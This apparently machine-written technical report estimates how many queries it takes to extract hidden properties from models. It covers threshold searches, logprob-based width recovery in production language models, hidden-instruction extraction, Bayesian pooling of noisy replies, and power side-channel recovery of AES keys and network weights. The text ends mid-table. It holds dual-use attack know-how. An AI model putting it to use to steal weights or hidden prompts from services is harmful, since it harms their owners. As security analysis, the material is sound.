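# Query budgets needed to extract hidden properties from machine learning models

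## What is being extracted and how the cost is counted

Many machine learning models run on their owner's computers and are available only through an interface. A customer sends an input, such as a photograph or a paragraph of text, and receives an output, such as a category or a written answer, often for a small fee per request. The customer never sees the model's weights (the numbers set by training), its architecture (the layout of the computation), its training data, or any instructions the owner adds before the customer's text. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the usual arrangement at cloud providers such as Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Owners restrict access for commercial reasons, since training and data collection are expensive, and for security, since a spam filter, for example, is easier to evade once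 the spammer knows how it works.

A model's outputs depend on its hidden parts, so an output can rule out some possibilities for what those parts are. With enough well-chosen queries, a person can sometimes work out a weight, an instruction, or which model is answering. Researchers call the attempt to copy a model or its parameters in this way model extraction, or model stealing. The number of queries needed ranges from one, for a simple classifier that explains its decisions, to millions, for the internal width of a commercial language model.

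In this report, a query is one request to a model together with its reply, and a sample is a query that repeats an earlier request to see how the reply varies at random. The target property is the hidden fact being extracted. The query budget is the number of queries someone can make, or the number needed to reach a stated goal.

### Kinds of target

Vidal and Ferry (2026), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization*, treat extraction as narrowing down the hidden facts that are consistent with everything an observer has seen so far. The secret is safe only while these candidates remain numerous or uninformative. The form of the candidates depends on the target.

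Some targets are whole numbers, such as the width of a network's layer, and an attacker's answer is either right or wrong. Others, such as a weight or a decision threshold, can take any value in a range, so an attacker can only narrow that range.

For other targets, the attacker chooses from a list of possible answers. The question may be which of twenty known models is behind the interface, or whether a certain medical record was in the training data. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020) mentions attacks on high-level facts of this sort, such as the training method or whether the network contains convolutions (filters that slide across an image). Even a short list can require a large query budget, because two candidates can give nearly identical replies.

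Text is harder to enumerate. With an alphabet of 30 characters, a hidden instruction of 100 characters has 30^100 possible values. But a language model can sometimes repeat the text outright, so that a single reply replaces a very long search. Recovering part of the text is also useful, so *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) counts the extraction of a prompt or training passage as successful if the recovered text's similarity to the original exceeds a chosen cut-off.

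The largest target is the whole function, meaning the model's output on every possible input.

### How close is close enough

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) provides the standard vocabulary for extracting whole functions. Exact extraction would reproduce every weight, which is impossible for many networks from outputs alone. For example, in a network built from ReLU units, which pass positive values through and replace negative ones with zero, doubling the weights and bias going into a unit and halving the weights coming out changes none of the network's outputs. The strongest attainable goal is therefore functional equivalence, meaning a copy that gives the same output as the original on every input, whatever its weights.

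Fidelity is a weaker goal. It is the rate at which the copy and the original agree on a specified set of inputs, whether or not their answers are correct. Task accuracy is how often the copy is correct, regardless of what the original outputs. If the original mistakes huskies for wolves, a copy that makes the same mistake gains fidelity but loses accuracy.

A fidelity figure is hard to interpret without knowing which inputs were used to measure it. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies of a small image classifier with the same data, starting weights and order of training examples as the original, so that the only differences came from irregularities in the graphics processor's arithmetic. The copies agreed with the original on 93.7% of ordinary test images but only 65.7% of random noise images. That is good enough for an attacker who wants a cheap substitute, but probably not for one who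 wants to predict the original's behaviour on strange inputs.

### A worked example

A very small model might take a number x between 0 and 1 and return yes if x is above a hidden threshold and no otherwise. A lender's credit score cut-off is one such threshold. The attacker wants to find an interval 1/1024 wide that contains the threshold.

The first query is x = 1/2. A yes puts the threshold below 1/2 and a no puts it at 1/2 or above, so either reply halves the interval. Each later query tests the midpoint of the remaining interval. After n queries the interval is 2^−n wide, so ten queries narrow it to 1/1024. No scheme can guarantee that width with fewer queries, because nine yes/no replies can form only 512 different sequences, and covering the range takes 1,024 intervals of that width.

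Halving is an adaptive plan, in which each query depends on the replies so far. In a fixed plan, the attacker chooses every query before seeing any reply. The obvious fixed plan is to try 1/1024, 2/1024 and so on up to 1023/1024. No shorter fixed plan is sure to work, since any gap wider than 1/1024 between neighbouring points might contain the threshold. An attacker who tries the points in order and stops at the first yes will need about 512 queries on average.

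Small changes to the problem move the number a good deal:

| Version of the problem | Queries |
|---|---|
| Halving, interval of 1/1024, certain success | 10 |
| The same, but success half the time is enough | 9 |
| The same as the first, with an interval of 1/1,048,576 | 20 |
| The same as the first, but the attacker already knows that the threshold lies between 1/2 and 5/8 | 7 |
| Fixed plan, interval of 1/1024, certain success | 1,023 |
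| The reply includes a score proportional to x minus the threshold | 2, and the answer is exact |

A query count is therefore incomplete without the conditions under which it holds. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2018) includes these conditions in its definition. The attacker knows the class of models to which the target belongs, may make at most q queries, and then outputs a candidate. The attack has complexity q if, for every target in the class, the candidate's error is at most a tolerance ε with probability at least γ. The definition also assumes that each query returns only a label, so it has to change when the interface returns more.

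How the budget grows as the tolerance ε shrinks matters more than its value at any one tolerance. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) explains that learning the threshold by halving takes a number of queries proportional to log(1/ε), while learning it from randomly drawn examples takes a number of examples proportional to 1/ε.

An attacker cannot always halve the possibilities with each query. Wang and Dughmi's counterexample is a model that returns "yes" only inside a hidden interval, which may be as narrow as a single point. If that point could be in any of n places, each "no" eliminates only one, so the attacker needs on the order of n queries, adaptive or otherwise. Neural networks can have the same problem. Jagielski and colleagues prove that some networks with one hidden layer of 3k units require on the order of p^k queries,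 where p is the number of values each input can take, even if the interface returns full scores. For 8-bit inputs and twelve hidden units, that is 256^4, or about four billion queries. This is a worst case, and practical attacks rely on assumptions that exclude it.

The number of queries also depends on whether the attacker can invent inputs. Suppose the model divides a plane with a straight line and the attacker may query only points from a given pool. If those points lie on a convex curve, a line can separate any one of them from the rest, so the attacker again faces the one-in-n search. If the attacker may query any point in the plane, the number of queries needed returns to log(1/ε).

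### What a reply contains

Jagielski and colleagues order interfaces by how much each reply contains. The lowest level is hard-label access, where the interface returns only the chosen class or text. The next levels add a confidence score for the top choice, then for the top few, then for all. The highest level returns full logits, the raw scores for each possible class or next token (a word or a piece of one) before the model converts them to probabilities. Language model interfaces have often offered an intermediate level called logprobs, the logarithms of the probabilities of the few most likely tokens.

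Richer replies lower the query budget because each one excludes more candidates. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the candidates, while a score with many digits gives an equation that the model's parameters must satisfy. Consider a classifier that multiplies each of d input features by a weight, adds a constant, and reports whether the total is positive. It has d + 1 unknowns, so if the interface also returns the total, d + 1 well-chosen queries give a system of equations with one solution. If the interface returns only labels, Chandrasekaran and colleagues put the number of queries for a closely related classifier at roughly 2d log(1/ε), where ε is the tolerance. For 100 features and a tolerance of one in a thousand, extraction takes 101 queries with totals and about 1,400 with labels alone (using natural logarithms), and the labels give only an approximation of the classifier.

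The effect also appears in commercial systems. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) measured the queries needed to reconstruct one logit through interfaces that let customers raise or lower the scores of chosen tokens. With the five highest logprobs visible, the attack took a quarter of a query per logit. It still worked with no logprobs at all, but the most efficient method then took 3.7 queries per logit, about fifteen times as many, and was somewhat less precise. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) covers attacks on language models more broadly, including attempts to extract hidden instructions. It reports about a thousand queries when only the answer is visible, about a hundred with logits, and a few dozen with the model's written reasoning.

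Explanations can reveal even more than scores. Some services tell a rejected applicant the smallest change that would have reversed the decision, called a counterfactual explanation. The shortest path to a flat boundary meets it at a right angle, so one counterfactual explanation reveals both the boundary's direction and its position. Vidal and Ferry cite a 2026 result that one counterfactual query is enough to recover a linear classifier completely when distance is measured in a straight line. Under some other measures of distance, the attacker needs one more query than the number of features.

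An attacker can learn about a model through side channels, which don't depend on its replies. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* notes that an attacker can steal a model without any queries by observing a processor's cache, though much less precisely than by querying. Timing and power use are also side channels. Most published query budgets assume that the attacker has access to none of them.

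### What the attacker already knows

Prior knowledge can greatly reduce the number of queries an attacker needs. Jagielski and colleagues tested this by copying a classifier of house-number photographs. An attacker that trained only on images the target had labelled reached 94.3% accuracy after 4,000 queries, while one that also trained on a large stock of unlabelled images reached 95.8% after 250. The second attacker also did better in a test with photographs of animals and vehicles. Most real attackers would probably gain less, because the unlabelled images were the target's own training set. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) observes that attackers with data from the problem domain need fewer queries and can manage even when the target returns only labels.

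### Units of cost

Queries are the natural unit for theory and the one that carries over best between services, but they are a poor guide to what an attack costs in money. Carlini and colleagues give the same upper bound of 40 million queries for finding the width of two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, but one cost $200 and the other $800. Language model providers mostly charge by the token, and the number of tokens doesn't always change in proportion to the number of queries. In one of the attacks by Carlini and colleagues, asking for ten tokens per reply instead of one cuts the queries per logit by a factor of ten but the tokens per logit by less than half, not counting any fixed overhead.

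Query budgets can also be measured in elapsed time, because providers cap the number of requests in a given interval. At a cap of 10,000 a minute, 40 million queries take nearly three days. Adaptive plans have a disadvantage that the query count does not show, because the ten halving queries must be sent one after another, whereas the fixed plan's 1,023 queries can all be sent at once if the cap allows it.

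Computation can be the attacker's main limit even when the replies already contain the answer. Carlini and colleagues recover a layer of weights only up to an unknown transformation. They note that if the provider stores weights in a coarse format of 4 or 8 bits, only one transformation would fit that format, but finding it is an integer problem with no known method that is fast in general. Some attacks also need shadow models, which the attacker trains offline with a known property to learn how that property shows in outputs. Such an attack may need very few queries to the target but a great deal of training beforehand, so a budget that lists only queries understates the computation required.

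### Who needs the number

Attackers need to know how many queries an extraction will take to decide whether it is worth attempting. Jagielski and colleagues divide attackers into thieves, who want the model without paying to develop it, and those doing reconnaissance, who want a copy they can use to prepare another attack. A thief can stop once the copy is useful, but reconnaissance usually requires fidelity, meaning that the copy's outputs match the original's.

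To set prices and rate limits, providers need a lower bound on the query budget, meaning a number of queries below which no attack can succeed. Most published figures instead record how many queries one method used, and a better method may need fewer. Carlini and colleagues showed that their best attack without logprobs was within a factor of two of the optimum, but such results are uncommon. In the broader of their two surveys, Zhao and colleagues judge current theory insufficient for quantifying the limits of extraction. Even if the bound were known, a limit based on it would not be easy to enforce. An attacker can spread queries over many accounts, and a limit that the provider tailors to a model's width discloses the width.

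Outside auditors also have to count queries, though their aim is to check a model rather than steal it. Vidal and Ferry describe methods that test whether a classifier treats groups unequally by sampling its decisions, without seeing its internals, until the evidence supports a verdict at a chosen probability of error. The auditor's budget is the number of queries this takes. A provider that removes scores from its replies to hinder model theft also increases the number of queries needed by any auditor who has to use the same interface.

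## Combining observations and measuring what remains uncertain

The halving search for a hidden threshold relies on every reply being correct, but replies are often noisy. A language model that picks its words partly at random can answer the same question in different ways, and a provider can add noise to the scores it returns. A noisy reply makes some values of the target property more likely than others without ruling any out. The attacker therefore has to combine many replies and needs to know the residual uncertainty, which is the uncertainty about the property that remains after those replies.

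### Averages, votes and weights

If the target property is a number and each reply is that number plus a random error, the attacker can average the replies so that errors in opposite directions partly cancel. For n independent replies with a typical error of σ, the typical error of the average is σ/√n. If σ is 0.5, the attacker needs 100 queries to reduce the typical error to 0.05 and 10,000 to reduce it to 0.005. Each further decimal place requires a hundred times as many queries, whereas the noise-free halving search needs only three or four more queries per decimal place. Averaging does not reduce an error that every reply shares, such as a constant that the provider adds to all scores.

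Suppose the property is a yes or no, both are equally likely beforehand, and each reply matches the truth with probability 0.6, independently of the others. An attacker who relies on one reply is wrong 40% of the time. The majority of 11 replies is wrong about 25% of the time, and reducing the error to 1% takes about 131 replies. It takes this many because the correct answer's average lead, relative to its random variation, grows only with the square root of the number of replies. After 131 replies, the lead averages 26 but typically varies by about 11 from run to run, so the majority can still be wrong.

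A vote counts every reply equally, which wastes information when some queries are more revealing than others. The attacker can instead weigh each reply by its log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of the reply's probability if the truth is yes divided by its probability if the truth is no. A "yes" contributes ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41, if the query gets the right answer 60% of the time, and ln(0.9/0.1), or 2.20, if it does so 90% of the time. A "no" contributes the same amount with a minus sign. Because the probabilities of independent replies multiply, their log-likelihood ratios add up to the total evidence. If the better query returns one yes and the weaker query returns three noes, no wins the vote three to one, but the total evidence is 2.20 − 1.22 = 0.98, or odds of about 2.7 to 1 in favour of yes.

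With more than two candidates, the attacker can keep a list of them with a probability beside each and update it after every reply using Bayes' rule. The attacker multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that reply if the candidate were true, then divides by the total so that the list again sums to one. Suppose four candidates have probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, and the next reply would occur with probability 0.1 under the first and fourth and 0.6 under the second and third. The products are 0.07, 0.12, 0.048 and 0.002, which add up to 0.24. The new probabilities are therefore about 0.29, 0.50, 0.20 and 0.01, and the second candidate has replaced the first as the most likely. If the attacker had started the second candidate at zero, however, no number of replies could have raised its probability.

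These rules pool evidence about one unknown at a time. Attacks that estimate a model's width instead stack many replies into a matrix and examine its structure.

### Stopping when the evidence is strong enough

An attacker who commits to 131 replies will often waste queries, because in many runs the answer is clear much sooner. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald proposed adding up the log-likelihood ratios as the observations arrive and stopping once the sum passes a limit in either direction. In the 0.6 example every reply has the same weight, so the attacker stops when one answer leads the other by a fixed number of replies.

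A lead of k replies gives odds of (0.6/0.4)^k, or 1.5^k, to 1 that the leading answer is correct. A lead of 11 gives odds of about 86 to 1, an error just above 1%. A lead of 12 gives about 130 to 1, an error just under 0.8%, so querying should stop at a lead of 12. The odds are the same whether that lead arises after 12 replies or after 200. The correct answer's lead grows by 0.2 per query on average, so reaching 12 should take about 60 queries. The exact average is 59 when the occasional runs that end on the wrong answer are included. That is less than half as many queries as the fixed vote needs, with a slightly lower error. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with equally low error rates needs fewer observations on average.

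The saving holds only on average. About one run in twenty needs more than 131 replies, and an attacker with a hard cap on queries must accept weaker evidence in those runs. The limit for stopping must also be fixed beforehand. If the attacker instead runs an ordinary 1% significance test after every reply and stops the first time it passes, each test adds another chance of a false alarm, and the overall error rate rises well above 1%.

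### When the assumptions fail

All these calculations assume replies are independent. Suppose the figure of 0.6 is how often different phrasings of a question get the right answer, but the model always gives the same answer to the same phrasing. Repeating one phrasing 131 times then yields 131 identical replies, so the attacker learns nothing more about the property after the first, and the majority is still wrong 40% of the time.

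Partial dependence is harder to notice and nearly as damaging. If every pair of replies has a correlation of ρ, then n replies are equivalent to only n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, which never exceeds 1/ρ. With a correlation of 0.1, 131 replies are equivalent to about nine independent ones, and 1,000 to slightly less than ten. The majority vote that would be wrong 1% of the time with independent replies is then wrong roughly one time in four. Varying the questions and spreading them over separate sessions both make replies less likely to share errors.

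A wrong reply model can make an attacker overconfident. An attacker who believes each reply is right with probability 0.6 will stop when one answer leads by 12 replies and claim 99.2% confidence. If the true probability is 0.55, that lead takes about 100 replies to build and the answer is wrong 8% of the time. If the replies are unrelated to the property, chance alone produces a lead of 12 after 144 replies on average, and the attacker is wrong half the time while still claiming 99.2% confidence.

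| Rule | True behaviour of the replies | Average replies | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right 60% of the time, independent | 131 | 1% |
| Majority vote | Right 60% of the time, correlation of 0.1 | 131 | roughly 25% |
| Stop at a lead of 12 | Right 60% of the time, independent | 59 | 0.8% |
| Stop at a lead of 12 | Right 55% of the time, independent | 100 | 8% |
| Stop at a lead of 12 | Unrelated to the property | 144 | 50% |

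Bayesian updating has the same weakness when the correct candidate is missing from the list. Because the probabilities must sum to one, they usually concentrate on whichever wrong candidate predicts the replies best, even if it predicts them poorly. To detect this, the attacker has to check whether the leading candidate predicts new replies well, not just better than the other candidates do.

### How many bits a reply carries

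Information theory sets a limit on every method of combining replies. The mutual information between a reply and the target property is the average number of bits the reply reveals about the property. A yes/no property with even odds holds one bit. A reply that matches it with probability 0.6 reveals 1 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 bits, or about 0.029.

A reply that moves the odds on a yes/no secret from even to 60:40 leaks only 0.029 bits, but it cuts the expected number of guesses from 1.5 to 1.4. Béguinot and Rioul (2024), in *What can Information Guess?*, derive a bound that explains how so little information can save a tenth of a guess. When a leak is small, the number of guesses it can save an attacker grows with the square root of the information leaked. A defence that cuts the information in each reply to a hundredth may therefore reduce the attacker's advantage from a single reply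 only to a tenth.

Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, turns bits into a minimum query budget. Suppose there are K equally likely candidates, no reply carries more than I bits, and the attacker accepts an error probability of e. Then the number of queries n must satisfy

n ≥ ((1 − e) log₂ K − 1) / I.

With 1,024 candidates, a 1% error and 0.029 bits per reply, the attacker needs at least 306 queries. With about a million candidates the minimum is about 647, so squaring the length of the list roughly doubles the budget. Choosing queries adaptively does not lower the bound, as long as no query can yield more than I bits. Kaneko and Baldwin's theorem on attacks against language models uses a similar division of bits needed by bits per query.

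The bound can be far below the number of replies an attack needs. For two candidates, this simple form gives no useful bound. The sharper version of the inequality gives 32 replies, while Wald's test needs 59. The gap is much larger in a one-in-n search, such as the search for a hidden point, where most replies carry far less than I bits.

### Grading attacks on cryptographic hardware

For decades, engineers who test smartcards and other encryption devices have measured partial progress towards recovering a secret. Their attacks use traces, which are recordings of a chip's power use or electromagnetic emissions during one run. A trace is the physical counterpart of a query because the attacker supplies an input and gets a recording that depends slightly on the secret.

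*Mitigating Power Attacks through Fine-Grained Instruction Reordering* (Chen, Diavastos and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual power attack on the AES cipher, whose 128-bit key consists of 16 bytes. The attacker works on one byte at a time, which replaces one search over 2^128 keys with 16 searches over 256 values each. A model of the chip predicts the power used at a certain step for each possible value of the byte, and the attacker scores each value by how closely the predictions match the measured power traces.

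Four measures describe how far such an attack has got:

- Success rate is the share of repeated attacks that put the correct value first after a given number of traces.
- Measurements to disclosure is the number of traces at which the attack first recovers the secret.
- Key rank is the position of the correct value on the attacker's list, sorted from most to least likely. Chen and colleagues count the candidates ahead of it, so a rank of 0 means success.
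- Guessing entropy is the average number of guesses needed to hit the correct value when the attacker works down that list. Chen and colleagues estimate it as the average key rank over repeated attacks, which again makes 0 the best score.

*Asymptotically Optimal Massey-Like Inequality on Guessing Entropy* (Tănăsescu, Choudary and colleagues, 2021) uses a formula for guessing entropy that requires only the attacker's probabilities. It multiplies the largest probability by 1, the second largest by 2 and so on, then adds the results. For the earlier list of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the guessing entropy is 0.70 + 0.40 + 0.24 + 0.08 = 1.42 guesses. The Shannon entropy, which measures the same uncertainty in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over the list, or about 1.23 bits. With no information about the four candidates, the values would be 2.5 guesses and 2 bits.

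Replies reduce uncertainty on average, but a single reply can increase it. In that example, the surprising reply that replaced the favourite raised the entropy from 1.23 to 1.54 bits and the guessing entropy from 1.42 to 1.72. The convergence curve from a single attack can therefore rise before it falls.

Guessing entropy is easy to calculate for one byte, but calculating it directly for a full AES key is impossible because it would require sorting a list of 2^128 entries. Entropy is much easier to calculate because the entropies of independent bytes add. Tănăsescu and colleagues therefore use a lower bound that depends only on the entropy H: guessing entropy is at least 2^H/e + 1/2, where e is 2.718. For the list of four candidates, the bound is 1.36, close to the true 1.42. An older bound by James Massey, 2^(H−2) + 1, holds only when at least two bits of uncertainty remain. Here it would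 give 1.59, which is above the true value.

Measurements to disclosure is the simplest of the four to report, but it can make a device look safer than it is. Suppose an attack has narrowed each of the key's 16 bytes to four equally likely values. By this measure the device is still secure, because the attack has not recovered the key. But only 4^16 keys remain, about 4.3 billion, and an ordinary computer can try them all in minutes against one known message and its encrypted form. As Chen and colleagues point out, an attacker can use computation in place of more traces and finish well before the correct key ranks first. A rank or guessing entropy curve would reveal this, because it shows how many keys the attacker would still have to try after each number of traces.

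An attacker who has narrowed the possibilities to a short list can finish by brute force only if they can recognise the right answer. With a cipher, they can try each key, since only the right one decrypts the message properly. Someone reconstructing a language model's hidden instruction may have no equivalent test, so a short list is less useful to them.

The number of traces needed also depends on the attack. Chen and colleagues designed a processor that delays some instructions at random to blur its power signal, and tested it with simulated traces. A standard correlation attack needed 470,000 traces, 261 times as many as on the unprotected processor. Summing neighbouring points in each trace before the attack cut the number to 22,250. An attacker who had first profiled an identical device under their own control needed 13,500 traces, 34 times as many as the same attack needed on the unprotected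 processor. Relying on the first test alone would have overstated the required budget by a factor of 35.

Standaert, Malkin and Yung (2006), in *A Unified Framework for the Analysis of Side-Channel Key Recovery Attacks*, propose reporting both an information measure, such as mutual information, which describes what the device leaks, and a security measure, such as success rate, which describes how well a particular attacker uses the leak. If a device leaks a good deal and a known attack still performs badly, a better attack probably exists. Averages of security measures can mislead. If nine attacks rank the correct key first and a tenth ranks it 991st, the average rank is 100 and the median is 1. Papagiannopoulos, Glamocanin and colleagues (2022), in *The Side-Channel Metrics Cheat Sheet*, review the common measures and note that they can conflict. Other areas use their own units, and research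 on training data, for instance, can express a leak as the number of training records that would have revealed as much.

### Reading a neural network's weights from a chip

The same methods work on neural networks, because a network multiplies its inputs by its weights and the power a chip uses depends on the numbers it handles. *Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (2024) treats an 8-bit weight much like a byte of a key, with 256 candidates from −128 to 127. Weights in 32-bit format are harder to recover because there are far more candidates and many are almost equal.

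In *Guess My Weight*, Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues (2026) exactly recovered one such weight, the first in a small network on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller for embedded devices. The attacker chooses the number that the chip multiplies by this weight, so they can easily predict the product for any candidate value.

The team first ran the network 50,000 times with known random weights and recorded the power traces. They grouped the traces by how many of the 32 bits in the product were ones, and picked five instants at which the power depended strongly on that count. For each count, they estimated the typical power at those instants and the spread around it. At the first instant, the noise was two to three times the difference in typical power between neighbouring counts, so a single trace revealed little about the count. Under the usual assumptions about noise, telling two neighbouring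 counts apart at that instant with a 1% error would take 87 to 195 repeats of the same input.

In the attack itself, the weight was fixed and the inputs varied. For each candidate weight, Fillo and colleagues predicted the product for every input, looked up how probable the recorded power was for that product, and summed the logarithms of these probabilities over all traces. They searched in three stages instead of scoring all the roughly two billion values that the 32-bit format allows between −2 and 2. A coarse search of 40,001 evenly spaced values, using only the leading bits of the product, selected six candidates. A finer search around each candidate chose the best one, and a last search compared 22,550 exact values.

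To measure the success rate, they repeated the attack 100 times with random selections from 5,000 recorded traces:

| Traces used | Attacks that recovered all 32 bits |
|---|---|
| 38 | 64% |
| 73 | 88% |
| 138 | 95% |
| 171 | 99% |
| 263 to 500 | 100% |

The rate rises steeply at first and then levels off. An extra 35 traces raised it from 64% to 88%, but a later 33 raised it only from 95% to 99%. If the 64% rate held for all 8.4 million representable weights between 1 and 2, Fano's inequality would imply that each trace carries at least a third of a bit, about twelve times as much as a reply in the 0.6 example.

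The figures at the top of the curve deserve some caution. Even a hundred successes in a hundred independent trials would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 3%, and these trials were not fully independent, since each recorded trace appeared in about ten of them. All the trials also concerned the same weight, 1.43, and the team profiled and attacked the same physical board. A real attacker would normally profile a different board of the same type, and the results do not show how many more traces the attack would then need.

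A high success rate for each weight also does not guarantee recovery of the whole network. If an attacker had a 99% chance of recovering each of this network's 67 weights, and errors were independent, they would get all of them right only about half the time. Later layers are also harder to recover because their inputs depend on weights the attacker has already estimated. *A Divide-and-Conquer Strategy for Hard-Label Extraction of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) lists this spread of errors from earlier layers to later ones among the known limits of correlation attacks on networks.

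Larger chips are noisier because they do many things at once. In *Kraken* (2026), Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues held a probe over the graphics processor of an Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for running AI models on devices, and recovered all 288 weights in the first layer of an image network. They give the average number of traces as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. Both figures are lower than the millions needed for *BarraCUDA* (2023), an earlier attack on graphics processors.

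Part of the gain came from extracting more observations from each trace. An image network applies the same weight to many parts of the picture, so the power depends on that weight at several moments in each run. When Horvath and colleagues combined three such moments, the rank of one example weight reached 0 just after 10,000 traces. The number of traces is therefore only a rough guide to the number of observations. The attack also relied on chosen inputs that isolated one weight at a time, and Horvath and colleagues expect recovering four weights together to take more traces.

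Defences can stop additional traces from reducing uncertainty. *Make Shuffling Great Again* (2025) tested a countermeasure that randomises the order of a network's operations, and a correlation attack could not separate right values from wrong ones even with 50,000 traces. This result is evidence about only one attack and does not put a lower bound on the budget, since better attacks quickly defeated Chen and colleagues' processor.

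### What an evaluator sees and an attacker does not

Only someone who already knows the secret can plot success rate and key rank. David and Wool (2019), in *Online Password Guessability via Multi-Dimensional Rank Estimation*, distinguish the attacker from the security evaluator. An attacker has to try candidates, starting with the most likely, until one works. A security evaluator knows the key and wants only its position on the attacker's list. The best algorithms estimate that position in a fraction of a second, generally to within a factor of two, without going through the list.

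The experiment by Fillo and colleagues shows how much the evaluator's and attacker's views can differ. When they added the traces in the order of recording, about 97% or more of the wrong candidates ranked below the true weight after ten traces. All 1,024 of its nearest neighbours ranked below it after seven. The remaining candidates were values such as a half, a quarter or 1/256 of the true weight, whose products have the same binary digits and differ only in scale. One of these ranked above the true weight until 446 traces. The evaluators could see that the true weight was close to the top the whole time. An attacker who stopped at 400 traces would have reported a weight of about 0.0056 instead of 1.43, with no sign of the error in the ranking.

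That order was unusually bad, since none of the 100 random selections failed at any tested size from 263 traces upwards. If the traces were fully independent, the recording order would be just another random order, and such a long delay would be rare bad luck. The measurements may instead have drifted slowly, which would violate the independence that the summed log-likelihoods assume. An attacker who gets only one series of traces cannot tell from the ranking alone which kind of run it is.

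An attacker can rehearse on a model or device whose secret they know and check how often a claimed confidence of 99% is right. They can also split the replies into two halves and see whether both give the same answer, shuffle the order of the replies and see whether the leading candidate changes, or hold back some replies and test whether the leading candidate predicts them. These checks catch many mistakes caused by noise, but they are weaker against an error that affects all the replies in the same way, since both halves will then agree on the same wrong answer.

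The entropy of the attacker's list therefore measures the attacker's belief, and it equals the real remaining uncertainty only if the reply model is right. With the earlier probabilities of 0.70, 0.20, 0.08 and 0.02, the attacker expects to need 1.42 guesses. If the reply model is poor and the truth is usually the fourth candidate, the real average is close to four. The attacker can detect this gap only by rehearsing on cases with known answers.

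### Fidelity at every budget

A copy of a whole model has no single correct value to rank, so researchers measure its fidelity to the original. Papers often report fidelity only at the end of the attack. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026), a review of attacks that exploit a model's explanations of its decisions, recommends an "anytime fidelity curve", which shows fidelity at every number of queries. It also recommends comparing how many queries different attacks need to reach the same fidelity.

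One of their examples shows why both are useful, although it uses accuracy instead of fidelity. An attack called MEGEX copies an image classifier with the help of gradients, which describe how the output would change with each pixel. After 20 million queries, its copy was 91.61% accurate, while a comparable attack without gradients reached 81.13%. Gradients therefore added about ten percentage points at that budget. But MEGEX had already reached 81.13% after 2.5 million queries, so an attacker satisfied with that accuracy would need only an eighth as many queries with gradients as without them. An attacker with only 100,000 queries can't rely on either comparison and would need to look at the early part of the curve.

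Researchers should also state whether the horizontal axis counts requests or model runs. Oksuz and colleagues warn that a single request for an explanation can require the provider to run the model many times. The number of requests determines whether an attack stays under a rate limit, while the number of model runs determines how much work the provider does.

Unlike key rank, fidelity can be measured without knowing the secret. The attacker sends fresh inputs to both the original model and the copy, then counts how often their outputs agree. If the true agreement rate is around 95%, about 460 queries to the original are enough to estimate it to within two percentage points. These queries also count toward the budget.

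## Recovering the weights of linear classifiers and ReLU networks

A copy of a model can match the original's outputs on 95% of inputs and still have very different weights. To recover the weights, an attacker treats each output as an equation or inequality that the weights must satisfy. The simplest target is a linear classifier, which outputs yes if the weighted sum of its d inputs, plus a constant called the bias, is positive.

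### Linear classifiers

If the interface returns a linear classifier's total (the weighted sum of its d inputs plus a bias), d + 1 queries are enough to recover the weights and bias. An input of all zeros gives the bias, and setting one input to 1 while leaving the rest at 0 gives the bias plus one weight. Many services return a probability p instead. In logistic regression, the usual linear model of this kind, the total is ln(p/(1 − p)), so the attacker can convert the replies and solve the same equations. Rounding is a bigger obstacle. Rounding a probability near 0.5 to two decimals makes the total uncertain by about 0.02 either way, so the attacker needs extra queries at other inputs to reduce the error.

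With labels alone, the attacker can learn only the boundary, where the total is zero, because multiplying all the weights and the bias by the same positive number changes no label. The boundary is flat, so d points on it determine it, just as two points determine a line and three determine a plane. To find a boundary point, the attacker takes one input labelled yes and another labelled no, then repeatedly halves the segment between them. Twenty halvings locate the point to within a millionth of the segment's length. For d = 10, the attack takes 10 × 20 = 200 queries, plus a few to find the starting inputs, compared with 11 queries when the interface returns totals.

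With yes/no replies, a better strategy could not reduce the number of queries by much. The boundary depends on ten unknown ratios, so recovering each to 20 bits requires 200 bits in total, and each reply provides at most one. A score in the common 64-bit format can provide about 50 bits.

The figure of 200 assumes that the attacker knows roughly where to look. A label-only bound that Lowd and Meek proved in 2005, cited in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* (Otto, Kurtz and colleagues, 2026), has an extra term for the range of possible weight sizes. If a weight is tiny, the boundary crosses that input's axis very far away, and the attacker has to find the right scale before halving can begin.

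Otto and colleagues also show how an attacker can work out which labels are still unknown partway through. For any new input, the attacker checks whether some classifier consistent with the replies so far would label it yes, and whether another would label it no. If only one label is possible, the attacker knows it without a query. The check is a linear programme, which standard software solves quickly. If the input is a single number, for example, a no at 0.2 and a yes at 0.7 settle every value below 0.2 and above 0.7, leaving only the values between them uncertain.

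### Counterfactual queries

One counterfactual query, which returns the nearest input with a different label, is enough to recover a linear classifier when the service uses straight-line (Euclidean) distance. Otto and colleagues prove the same for every differentiable distance measure, meaning one with no sharp corners. The reply is d numbers, so it can contain as much information as hundreds of labels.

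If the service measures the size of a change by adding up the changes to each feature, the smallest change that reverses the decision usually alters only the feature with the largest weight. The attacker gets an exact point on the boundary without the twenty halvings, but learns little about the boundary's direction, so the bound rises to d + 1 queries.

They also consider robust counterfactuals, which still reverse the decision if the applicant slightly misses the suggested change. With these, the attacker needs an ordinary label query alongside each counterfactual query, which doubles the total number of queries.

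| What the service returns | Queries for d = 10 | Result |
|---|---|---|
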